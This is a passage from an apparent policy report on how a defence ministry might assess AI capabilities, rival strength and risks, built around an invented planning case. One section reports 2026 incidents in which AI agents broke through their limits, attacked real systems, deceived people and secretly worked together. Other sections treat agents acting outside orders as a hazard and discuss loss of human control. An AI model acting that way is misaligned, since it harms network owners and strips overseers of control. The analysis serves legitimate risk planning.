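AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. To measure what AI adds to what people can already do, researchers have to give it to some people and withhold it from others. In a randomised laboratory trial published in 2026, researchers asked novices to do a series of biology tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

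AI therefore gave the novices no measurable help in completing the whole series. The result does not show that AI hindered them, because so few people in either group succeeded that one or two more successes could have changed which group did better. The trial used models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026, so the best-designed evidence on this question comes from tests of systems more than a year old.

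This is a common difficulty with human trials, which take months to recruit for, run and analyse. A ministry can avoid some of the delay by running small trials with its own staff and current tools. The results will be less precise, but they will concern the people and work the ministry cares about.

### Estimating what rivals can do

Planners usually begin with a rival's released models because anyone can test them. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights. Analysts measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding the leading closed model it matches and counting the months between their release dates.

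Across all kinds of task, one measure puts the lag at about four months. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports estimates from three to seven months. On cyber tasks, AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the cyber lag was six to ten months. The lag differed between the two models on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it, but V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months before V4-Pro.

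The ministry can use the lag to estimate when abilities that only a few firms now offer will be available to everyone. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag on cyber tasks stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. Anyone who downloaded it could remove its safeguards, which would bring conditions closer to those in AISI's test. This forecast could easily be wrong, but the ministry can check it in spring 2027.

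The lag is much less useful for estimating the strength of a rival state. Carlos Perez of TrustedSec, a security company, told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not made public. American companies also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it appears. None of these comparisons can show whether a rival's soldiers have the software or know how to use it.

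Planners can put rough limits on the secret models by counting chips. The calculation is:

training computation = number of chips × operations per second × share of time in use × seconds

Suppose a rival has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Planners can compare this with the computation used to train known models to see what the rival might have trained.

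An analyst can check this estimate against the site's electricity supply. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the data centre needs 75 megawatts. If the site's power lines can carry only 30 megawatts, it can run at most 20,000 of the chips, and the estimate falls to about 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations. All of these inputs are invented, but the real calculation works the same way.

Trade records can overstate or understate a country's supply of chips. The Cipher Brief reports that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips but that none had arrived, partly because Beijing was steering its firms towards domestic suppliers. An analyst who counted licences would have counted chips that China did not have. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had relied partly on restricted American chips, which would not appear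 in records of legal sales to China.

A chip count also misses differences in talent, since a rival with good researchers can train a better model with the same chips. A rival can also train its model on the answers of a better foreign one, a method called distillation, or steal the foreign model. Talent is harder to count than chips. Scientific papers and job advertisements give some idea of where researchers work, but researchers in secret military programmes rarely publish. Planners should therefore treat the chip count as a guide to what a rival could train by itself, and judge the risk of theft separately.

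To judge a rival's military adoption of AI, planners have to look at what its forces do. Purchase notices and training courses suggest what those forces have fielded, and exercises give some evidence of what they use well. Analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that DeepSeek's technology had become part of the Chinese military's health system, according to The Cipher Brief. This is evidence of fielding in hospitals, but it does not show that the military uses the technology to select targets.

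The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months matters little militarily because armed forces need years to absorb AI. That is probably true of supply and planning, where thousands of people have to change how they work, but much less true of cyberattacks, which a small team with one good model could carry out. The same article claims that China could put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States would have to pass a bill first. This is an exaggeration, because many Pentagon staff already use AI.

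### Looking at one's own institutions

A ministry can examine its own forces far more easily than a rival's, but its officials have more reason to judge them generously. The British government tries to correct for this in its National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how well prepared it is for emergencies. The review compares each of 23 response capabilities with the worst plausible version of the relevant risks. In 2026, the government set up a dedicated team to challenge the assessment for the first time, with support from the Government Office for Science, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

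The government has not published the results and says only that it is acting on "systemic findings", so outsiders can't tell how much the challengers changed. But the method is worth copying. A related review of local emergency services has covered cyberattacks, telecommunications and fuel shortages, and helped departments find gaps between local and national plans. A defence ministry could make the same comparison between its headquarters, which is likely to have an excellent manual for software failures, and a depot where staff may not have read it.

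In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's oversight of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February. The audit found seven of the ten posts in the responsible AI division empty. By April, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its own plan for responsible AI, Oliverio reports, and a council meant to help its branches solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

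Empty posts in an office don't by themselves show that the department is using AI badly. The Pentagon leaves most of the detailed work to the services and agencies, which have their own staff for it. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, also said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that a reorganisation had allowed the office to move much more quickly. But he was talking about delivering AI, while GAO was asking whether anyone checked it. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the reorganisation, although the Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage.

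GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of 378 are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department, but the uncertainty about monitoring in those three projects is still worth fixing.

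Earlier audits suggest why such basic information is missing. The Pentagon has not yet carried out GAO's recommendation to make someone responsible for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged federal agencies to collect and apply the lessons of buying AI. A ministry that doesn't know who its AI specialists are, or why its last AI purchase went wrong, will have trouble judging what it can do with the next one.

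Section 1533, the law that requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, will produce better evidence about the systems themselves. The U.S. Congress asked for performance standards, test procedures and security requirements, and allowed the Pentagon to reuse other agencies' assessments. The team that writes the assessment framework must match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the system's intended use.

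Under the law, a system is major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it is part of an important information system or materially affects one. An AI tool that 60 staff officers use to plan a division's movements would not qualify, however much harm a bad plan could do. Congress also did not explicitly ask whether staff use the systems well or could manage without them. Planners will therefore probably learn a good deal from the assessments about what the Pentagon has fielded, but less about what it uses effectively. The chief digital and AI officer heads the team, and that office also contains the understaffed division that GAO examined.

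Aaron Estes, a former defence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's main obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. One reason for the gap is that most military AI needs a connection to a distant data centre, and an enemy will try to cut that connection. A headquarters can therefore lose a tool at the start of a war even if it worked reliably in peacetime.

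### Writing the findings down

The planners give each finding a level, a range, the date of the evidence and a confidence rating, because the people who do the risk assessment can't use a finding such as "the rival is strong in AI". The range covers the values the planners think plausible, and the confidence rating reflects how good the evidence is. Confidence is high if independent kinds of evidence agree and the conditions were realistic, moderate if there is one good test, and low if the evidence is indirect or depends on a disputed choice.

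| Finding | Level | Range | Evidence from | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI systems complete half of software tasks of this length | Demonstrated | At least 16 hours, upper limit unknown | March 2026 | Low |
| AI breaks into a small hardened network that nobody is watching | Demonstrated | 15 to 43 hours (two models' medians) | December 2026 | Moderate |
| AI does the same against an alert security team | Not demonstrated | Unknown | December 2026 | Low |
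| Open-weight models match leading closed models on cyber tasks | Demonstrated | 4 to 7 months later | 2026 | Moderate |
| The rival redirects a brigade | Effectively used | 10 to 18 hours | Two exercises in 2026 | Low |

The last row belongs to the invented case. The planners based its range on two exercises the rival held in peacetime, then widened it because troops may be slower under fire or faster with better software. The retired general's guess of 12 hours falls within the range. But the ministry's brigade takes six hours to start moving, so if the rival needs only 10 hours, that would leave four for a new plan instead of the six the minister approved.

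Findings about AI go out of date quickly. If time horizons keep doubling every four to seven months, a year-old figure will be too low by a factor of three to eight. The planners decide to review the findings about AI every three months and those about their own forces once a year, or after any major exercise.

### The ministry's gaps

In November 2026 the planners test the ministry against its four needs. For the first, the supply officer switches off the software at two depots for three days without warning the clerks. For the second, friendly hackers break into an office network. For the third, the AI engineer reviews the repair records of the last 20 dangerous faults, which took between one and 31 days to fix. For the fourth, a brigade's staff officers write six new plans by hand and six with an AI tool lent by a foreign firm.

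| Need and standard | What the ministry can do now | Gap | Where the gap is widest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supply units without the usual software: start within 12 hours, deliver 60% of normal, continue for 30 days | Starts in 18 to 22 hours and delivers 35% to 45%; tested for three days | 6 to 10 hours late and 15 to 25 percentage points short; unknown after day three | Gatekeepers, if the delay becomes a complete cut-off | Moderate |
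| 2. Cut off a compromised network within one hour and keep orders moving for 14 days | Cuts it off in 4 to 6 hours by day and up to 20 at night; radios carry orders for 3 to 5 days | 3 to 5 hours by day, up to 19 at night; 9 to 11 days of orders | Open Field | Moderate |
| 3. Repair dangerous faults within 72 hours | Met the standard for 9 of 20 faults | 11 of 20 late, the worst by 28 days | Open Field | High |
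| 4. Issue a new brigade plan within six hours | 9 to 11 hours by hand; 7 to 9 with the AI tool | 3 to 5 hours by hand; 1 to 3 with the tool | Gatekeepers | Low |

The ministry fails all four standards, so each need enters the risk assessment as a gap. The supply officer is less discouraged than the minister because the clerks delivered more on the third day than on the first. Nobody knows whether the clerks would keep improving for 30 days or become exhausted after 10.

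The delay is long at night because nobody watches the office network between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. An evening attack can therefore run for 14 hours before staff begin the four to six hours of work needed to stop it. A model as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra in its median run would finish the attack in that time.

The engineer has strengthened her objection to the 72-hour repair standard. After the AISI test, Haigh advised dealing with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and only two of the 20 repairs took less than 36 hours. The planners keep the figure the minister signed, but tell the minister that a 24-hour standard would make an already large gap enormous.

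The AI tool saved the staff officers about two hours per plan, even after counting the time they spent checking its work. They needed the checks because two of the six drafts routed fuel trucks over a bridge that could not bear their weight. The tool also ran in the firm's data centre abroad. The planners therefore record it as demonstrated but not fielded, and do not count on it in any scenario where the ministry might lose the connection.

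Finally, the planners look at why it took four to six hours to cut off the office network during the day. The technicians needed 20 minutes, and the duty officer spent the rest of the time trying to reach a general with the authority to approve it. The ministry can give the duty officer that authority at no cost, so the planners enter zero as the first figure in the cost column.

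## Risk assessment when likelihoods are unknown

The ministry falls short of all four of its standards, but some gaps are more dangerous than others. The planners concentrate on two hazards. Hazard X is an attack on the networks that run the ministry's supplies. Hazard Y is AI agents acting outside their orders in military networks. (An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions by itself, such as changing files or sending messages, instead of only answering questions.) The planners can find plenty of past attacks that resemble X, but they have almost no record of incidents like Y.

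### Likelihood and impact

In the standard method, officials score each risk for likelihood and impact, then rank the risks by the two scores together. Britain uses this method in its National Security Risk Assessment, an internal government review. The UK government published the public version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, in July 2026.

According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), each risk belongs to a department or other public body, which writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. Under guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and supported by evidence, such as intelligence or historical precedent. Every department has to write the same kind of scenario so that the government doesn't compare the best case of a flood with the worst case of a power cut.

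Officials then estimate how likely that scenario is. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) uses a similar method for health hazards, in the same order. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the remaining steps. Officials score impact from 1 to 5, based on the most severe consequences across seven areas that include human welfare, the economy and security. Panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the scores, and the results go on a five-by-five grid. Officials estimate likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over only two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks, because these can change much faster.

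The American armed forces use the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, which also combines probability with consequence. The Joint Staff (2023) set it out in a manual, CJCSM 3105.01B, which a newer edition has replaced. The manual has a separate part on risk to strategy, which is closer to the ministry's problem than the risk of a single operation.

The US Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk*, which is voluntary and meant for people who work with military AI, shows how such scoring works. An assessor looks up each risk's score in a matrix, chooses a precaution and scores the risk again. For example, an extreme consequence scores 12 if it is likely and 4 once a precaution has made it very unlikely. The assessor then adds up the scores in each of six categories, such as technological and political risks, and a decision-maker sets the limits.

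| Likelihood score | UK risk register | Pentagon AI guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | About 0–20% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | About 21–50% |
| 3 | 1–5% | About 51–80% |
| 4 | 5–25% | About 81–100% |
| 5 | Over 25% | No such score |

The Pentagon's probability bands are far too wide for rare disasters. An extreme consequence scores 4 whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in six. In one of the guide's examples, a system is acceptable if every risk scores below 6, the scores in each category total less than 30, and there is no risk of harm to people or the environment. A one-in-six chance of disaster would meet the first condition. Only the third condition might rule out such a system, but taken literally it would also rule out an ordinary army truck, since any truck could injure someone.

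The guide is better on connections between AI systems. If one system depends on another, the assessor adds part of the second system's risk to the first. In the guide's example, the connection has a strength of 30%, so a score of 7 in the second system adds 2.1 to the first. A ministry whose supply and planning tools run on the same model needs to be reminded of such connections, although it will rarely know their strength well enough to justify a figure as precise as 2.1.

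### Where AI does not fit

The British method estimates likelihood over two years for deliberate harm, such as an attacker wrecking the ministry's records, and over five years for accidental harm, such as an AI agent doing the same damage by mistake. AI could change so much in five years that a single likelihood would have to cover very different systems. A two-year period reduces this problem but doesn't cover the ministry's four-year budget.

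British officials also leave out highly unlikely extremes before they score any risks. They did this even before the pandemic, when the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* excluded "highly implausible scenarios". Leaving out extremes is reasonable for floods, because long records show which floods are extreme. But officials don't know how likely different AI scenarios are, so they can't tell which ones to leave out.

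Covid-19 showed that scores for likelihood and impact can both be about right while the scenario behind them is wrong about how the harm happens. Officials had rightly ranked a pandemic as a leading danger, but they had prepared for influenza and not for a disease that spread without symptoms. Similarly, a ministry could give "major network failure" a high score and then prepare only for outsiders breaking in. An AI agent that already had a valid password would get past most of those preparations.

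The UK government now plans for "disease X", an unknown pathogen. It puts the likelihood at 5–25% and assumes that up to half the population would fall ill, while accepting that the true share could be higher or lower. This is an improvement because officials no longer base their whole plan on one familiar disease. They also prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services.

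The British government treats AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. The bodies responsible for each emergency must show how AI could make it worse. This works well for cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. It is less clear which body would be responsible for a sudden emergency that began with the government's own AI.

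### Two hazards, several rankings

The planners measure losses in units of one brigade out of action for one week. They estimate that hazard X would cost 10 units and hazard Y 100, because agents inside military networks could disrupt every brigade's orders and records at once. The expected loss is:

expected yearly loss = yearly likelihood × loss if it happens

| | Hazard X: attack on supply networks | Hazard Y: AI agents outside their orders |
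|---|---|---|
| Yearly likelihood | 5–20% | 0.1–5% |
| Loss if it happens | 10 | 100 |
| Expected yearly loss | 0.5–2 | 0.1–5 |
| Period under the British method | Two years | Five years |
| Likelihood over that period | 10–36% | 0.5–23% |
| British likelihood score | 4 or 5 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| Pentagon guide's likelihood score | 1 | 1 |

The ranges of expected loss overlap, so either hazard could be worse. Y is worse if it is more than a tenth as likely as X. If X has a 10% chance of happening in a year, for example, the planners only need to know whether Y's chance is above 1%, but their range for Y extends well above and below that.

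Taking the middle of each range doesn't settle which hazard ranks first, because two reasonable ways of finding the middle give opposite rankings. The average of the two ends is 12.5% for X and 2.55% for Y, which gives expected losses of 1.25 and 2.55 and puts Y first. But Y's range runs from 0.1% to 5%, and for such a wide range many analysts would use the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two ends). That is 10% for X and about 0.7% for Y, which gives expected losses of 1 and 0.7 and puts X first.

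The British scores use the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the yearly likelihood and *n* the number of years. The longer period makes Y look more likely. Over two years, Y's range would be 0.2% to 10%, with its lower end on the border of the lowest band. With these yearly figures, both hazards get a 1 for likelihood on the Pentagon guide's scale, so only their consequences would separate them.

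Experience will not soon narrow the range of likelihoods for Y. The ministry would need 59 years without an incident to rule out a yearly likelihood of 5% with 95% confidence (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), and about 3,000 years to rule out 0.1%. Fifty-nine similar ministries could collect 59 years of records in one year, but they would have to share their secrets, and they would be using different AI by the next year.

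### Ranking by severity, exposure, warning and reversibility

The planners therefore compare the hazards on four factors they can examine more directly. Severity is the size of the loss. Exposure is how much of the ministry the hazard could reach today. Warning time is how long staff would have between the first sign and serious damage. Reversibility is how fully and quickly staff could undo the damage.

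| | Hazard X | Hazard Y | Worse hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 10 | 100 | Y |
| Exposure | Every depot depends on the networks, and nobody watches the office network at night | The ministry has not yet given any AI agent access | X today, perhaps Y after fast adoption |
| Warning time | Probably hours, if someone is watching | Possibly minutes, because the agent already has access | Y |
| Reversibility | About 30 days to install a replacement system | Months, because staff would not know which orders and records to trust | Y |

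The planners don't add these judgements into a total, just as Mengesha and colleagues don't total their ratings. Y is worse in three of the four rows, but the exception matters more than that count suggests, because the ministry's own decisions largely determine Y's likelihood. An AI agent can't misuse a network it has no access to. Option A, fast adoption, would increase the exposure, and option B would keep it low. The minister wouldn't see this difference if the assessment gave a single likelihood for Y.

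The serious weakness of this approach is that if planners ignore likelihood completely, the worst harm anyone can imagine goes to the top of the list, and a ministry could spend its budget on asteroid defence. Planners therefore need a minimum test of plausibility. They ask whether anyone can describe each step by which the harm would happen, and whether anyone has seen the most doubtful step happen in practice. Until the summer of 2026, Y would have had difficulty meeting the second requirement.

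### What security professionals believe

When there are no past events from which to estimate likelihoods, planners can ask people who work on these problems. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. The respondents answered more than 70 questions on subjects from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

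For the question closest to hazard Y, respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. If the chance were the same every year, the median would be equivalent to about 4% a year, and the middle half to 1.6% to 13%.

The respondents were not estimating the same event as the ministry, so their figures should not go straight into its table, where they would make Y the worse hazard in most calculations. AI could operate outside human control somewhere in the world without affecting this ministry. The phrase could also cover anything from an agent that ignores an instruction for an afternoon to a permanent loss of control, and only a permanent loss of control would justify a loss of 100 or more. Some of the wide spread in the estimates may come from people imagining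 different events.

Respondents also split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede a system with human-level intelligence in all domains, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Asked whether operators could detect an agent that exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended entirely on how people had built and set up the system, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. The 48% answer is more useful to planners, because it means they should ask a supplier how staff would stop its agent, and then watch someone do it.

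Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked experts for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and for the highest probability that society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of those, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16% put it in the same range. The report gives the combined figure of 61%, which is about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the whole sample. Its statement that most experts think the risk already exceeds their limit is therefore wrong, even for those 56.

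The sample is also far from random. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and paid $150 to each person who finished. All participants were based in the United States. People who already worry about AI were probably more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions, as the researchers more or less concede. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, published a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. These facts don't make the answers insincere, but they are reasons not to treat 33% as a measurement. A planner can still learn from the survey that experienced officials take loss of control seriously and disagree widely about its likelihood.

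### AI agents in real systems

Stronger evidence came just after the survey closed, in July and August 2026, when several organisations disclosed that AI agents had broken through the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and a press report about a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. They conclude that AI agents have now shown in practice that they can carry out an attack from start to finish, deceive people and secretly work together.

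The incidents show the ministry that Y is plausible, since agents do sometimes exceed their limits. The AI engineer now wants to raise the bottom of Y's estimated range from 0.1% to 1%. The retired general objects that several of the incidents took place during tests of hacking ability, and an agent told to attack a practice target is more likely to attack the wrong target than an agent told to plan fuel deliveries.

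Both have a point, and the published incidents can't resolve the disagreement, because estimating a likelihood requires counting the runs without incidents as well as those with them. Four incidents in a thousand agent runs would be alarming, while four in a billion might be tolerable. The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them and who discloses them, and armed forces tend not to publicise their failures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues themselves ask what instructions the agents had, and whether incidents at two leading developers reflect a new level of ability or a coincidence.

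The planners keep 0.1% as the bottom of the range and record the engineer's figure next to it. Using her figure instead would raise Y's lowest expected loss from 0.1 to 1. X's expected loss ranges from 0.5 to 2, so the planners still could not rank X and Y.

### Acting too soon and waiting too long

So far the planners have mostly counted harm from what the ministry might do or suffer, but they also have to count harm from what it fails to do in time. The ministry needs 15 to 17 hours to plan a brigade's new route by hand and get the brigade moving, while the rival seems to need 10 to 18. With the AI tool, the ministry would need 13 to 15. If war came in a year when the minister was still waiting for a safer version, the two hours the tool would have saved could matter.

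In its "AI Acceleration Strategy" of January 2026, the Pentagon settled this comparison in favour of speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in June the president issued a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and bring in leading AI models faster. The argument for speed is strongest where an opponent is already using AI, because a six-hour procedure is too slow to defend against a machine-speed attack.

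Others want safeguards first. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. Several members of Congress then proposed legal limits on military AI, and in July a Senate committee approved a narrower ban that would prevent AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In the survey, 96% of respondents said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

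The two camps agree more than they appear to. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of the survey's respondents chose slow response, more than chose anything else. The respondents also leaned slightly towards caution when they had to balance the speed of AI development against safety. These positions are compatible because a ministry can respond to attacks much faster without giving an AI agent any new powers, for example by letting the duty officer cut off a network.

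Where speed and safety do conflict, a rough calculation can compare the risks of delaying and rushing. Suppose the chance of war in any year is 2%, and fighting without AI planning tools would add 40 units to the ministry's losses. Delaying the tools by a year then adds 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 units to expected losses. Rushing them into service would make hazard Y more likely, and each extra percentage point adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. The two risks are equal if rushing makes hazard Y 0.8 percentage points more likely, so the disagreement is about whether the increase would be larger or smaller than that.

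An official should therefore agree with the Pentagon if they think that rushing adds 0.3 points, but not if they think it adds 2. The evidence available in 2026 cannot rule out either estimate. A great power that expects to face a well-armed rival might also lose far more than 40 units by waiting, so the Pentagon could be right about the United States and still be a poor guide for a mid-sized ally.

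The calculation also assumes that the ministry must adopt every use of the AI tool or none. In the November test, the tool only drafted plans, and officers checked them before anyone moved. This use provides most of the time savings with little risk of hazard Y, though an officer in a hurry might miss the bridge that can't carry a fuel truck. The risk rises sharply when the tool can send orders itself. "Adopting AI" is too broad an activity to have one level of risk, so the planners score drafting and sending separately.

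The two mistakes also differ in how easily the ministry can correct them. The minister can end a delay with a signature, although training staff would still take months. Fast adoption is harder to reverse once clerks have forgotten the manual procedures and the ministry has scrapped the old equipment. But the ministry can't correct a delay that leaves it unprepared on the first day of a war.

### Planning for the worst

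Assuming the worst may seem safest when nobody knows the likelihoods. Chorev and Predd (2025) make a careful version of this case in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They recall that the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. Policymakers could see many of the underlying forces beforehand, but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms events might take. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive. They want leaders to prepare for hard choices and take practical steps now to reduce the risks and make the United States more competitive.

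This is milder than the title. They say plainly that nobody can know AI's exact course, and they ask officials to weigh competing strategies "with humility and caution". A ministry that followed their advice would have plans ready for a crisis without acting as if it had begun, which is hard to object to. Their examples are less persuasive as evidence of how much to spend, because all three crises did happen. A fair test would include the crises that governments spent heavily to prepare for but that never came, which few people remember.

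The first problem with the stronger version, in which planners actually assume the worst, is its cost. Suppose full protection against hazard Y costs as much each year as losing 3 units. The protection is worth buying if Y's yearly likelihood is above 3%, but at 0.1% the ministry would be paying 30 times the average loss it prevents. The same money could have paid for a night watch against hazard X at every depot.

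Assuming the worst can also provoke a rival. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1976 that many conflicts arise from how leaders perceive each other rather than from a real clash of interests. Leaders who see an arms build-up as aggressive will justify a hard response, even if the other side is arming only out of fear. For example, if a rival uses AI to coordinate its air defences, the ministry might assume that it is preparing to attack and build a force to disable those defences. The rival would then have good reason to fear an attack. The danger is worth taking seriously, since 54% of the survey's respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% expected it to reduce that risk.

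This objection doesn't apply to every precaution, because no rival will feel threatened by a binder of telephone numbers or a second set of radios. For each proposal, the planners can ask how the rival's generals would react if they read about it in a newspaper. Most of the measures in option B wouldn't alarm them.

Planning for the worst case is also difficult because there is more than one, and they call for opposite actions. The ministry should adopt AI as fast as it can if the worst case is a rival with far better AI, but it should keep AI agents out of its networks if the worst case is losing control of them. A planner who assumes the worst still has to choose between these cases, and will probably choose the one that supports what he or she already wanted to do.

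The planners use the two kinds of worst case for different purposes. They use a reasonable worst case, as the British do, to decide how large a capability should be, such as how many days of fuel deliveries to plan for. They use extreme cases only to check whether the country could still defend itself afterwards. If it could not, they look for the cheapest measure that would enable it to, even if they think the case very unlikely. They do not base the size of the whole budget on an extreme case.

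### Two lists for the minister

The planners give the minister two ranked lists of risks instead of the single list the minister wants, because the order depends on a decision that only the minister can make.

| Rank | If AI agents have no access to military networks | If AI agents can send orders and change records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack on supply networks | AI agents acting outside their orders |
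| 2 | The rival redirects its forces first | Attack on supply networks |
| 3 | AI agents acting outside their orders | The rival redirects its forces first |

Attacks on supply networks are near the top of both lists, so the case for faster repairs and a night watch doesn't depend on anyone's view of AI agents. Y is first on the second list because it is the most severe hazard, comes with the least warning and is the hardest to undo. The finance ministry official notices that the price of option A doesn't cover this change, and asks the planners to add the cost of monitoring the agents.

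The retired general complains instead that both lists cover only the ministry's own agents. The rival may be tempted to adopt AI just as quickly, with no better idea of how likely an accident is. If one of the rival's agents attacked the ministry's networks against orders, the ministry would have a few hours to decide whether the attack was a mistake or the start of a war.

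## Effects assessment: what AI would change in security and power

If the ministry mistook an accidental attack by the rival's AI for the start of a war, the consequences would be far worse than losing supply software for a few days. In the effects assessment, the planners work out what would happen after other people reacted, such as whether the rival would become more ready to attack and whether allies would still send troops. They ask the same questions about AI's benefits, which a list of risks leaves out.

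### From a capability to an effect

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) expect AI's most important effects to be indirect. The marine chronometer had effects of this kind. Clockmakers developed it for merchant ships, so that sailors could work out their longitude. Navies adopted it too, and countries that had been safe from European fleets soon became vulnerable. An official who assessed the chronometer only as a better clock would have missed its effect on the balance of power.

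To find indirect effects, the planners write out a chain of effects for each AI capability. They start with what the AI can do, then ask who would use it, what the direct result would be, and how rivals, allies and criminals would respond. Finally, they ask how all this would change deterrence (a rival's belief that an attack would fail or do it more harm than good), the risk that a conflict escalates, economic strength, or alliances.

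CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a shorter chain in its 2020 study *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*. The chain ran from technology to military capabilities, such as speed and endurance, and then to deterrence, military effectiveness and the ability to operate with allies. The ministry's planners add separate steps for use and for responses, because a forecast can be right about the technology but wrong about its use or the responses to it.

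| Step | AI that finds faults in software | AI that drafts military plans |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Attackers look for ways into the port's systems, and the port's engineers look for faults to repair | Staff officers redirect a brigade |
| Direct result | More attacks, but fewer faults to exploit | A new plan about two hours sooner |
| Responses | Attackers turn to weaker targets, and allies ask whether the port is safe | The rival speeds up its own planning or cuts the link to the data centre |
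| Possible change | Allies hesitate to send troops through the port, or trust it more than before | A surprise attack becomes less likely to succeed, unless the rival also saves two hours |

The same capability can help attackers or defenders, so the planners can't label it good or bad at the top of the column.

Asking which military contest the AI would affect helps connect its direct result to a change in power. Burdette's RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, uses four: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. For example, AI that drafts plans faster might help a central headquarters keep control of a battle, but only while its communications work.

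### Why more activity may bring little effect

A large gain at one step of a process can shrink by the next. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The usual gap may be smaller, since 180% is a maximum, but an official who had measured only coding would have greatly overestimated what users gained.

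One likely reason is that writing code is only part of the work, and people still have to test it and decide what to release. The ministry's brigade has the same problem. The AI tool cut planning time by about 20% but the length of the whole operation by only about 12%, because the brigade still needs six hours to start moving.

Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on whether armed forces can absorb it. He compared a force that can't to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) similarly told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that, judging by the history of military innovation, adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first.

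Cyberattacks have also achieved less than many strategists expected. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that three characteristics of publicly known cyber operations have mostly confined them to tactical uses. He expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Planners should therefore neither assume that breaking into more networks will win more wars nor rule it out.

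Sometimes improvements in AI have no effect until they reach a threshold. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap in military planning, a move that looks attractive at first but turns out badly several decisions later. Suppose a shortcut strands a convoy at the fifth decision. A planning system that looks two, three or four decisions ahead will choose the shortcut, but one that looks five ahead will avoid it.

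### Three frameworks

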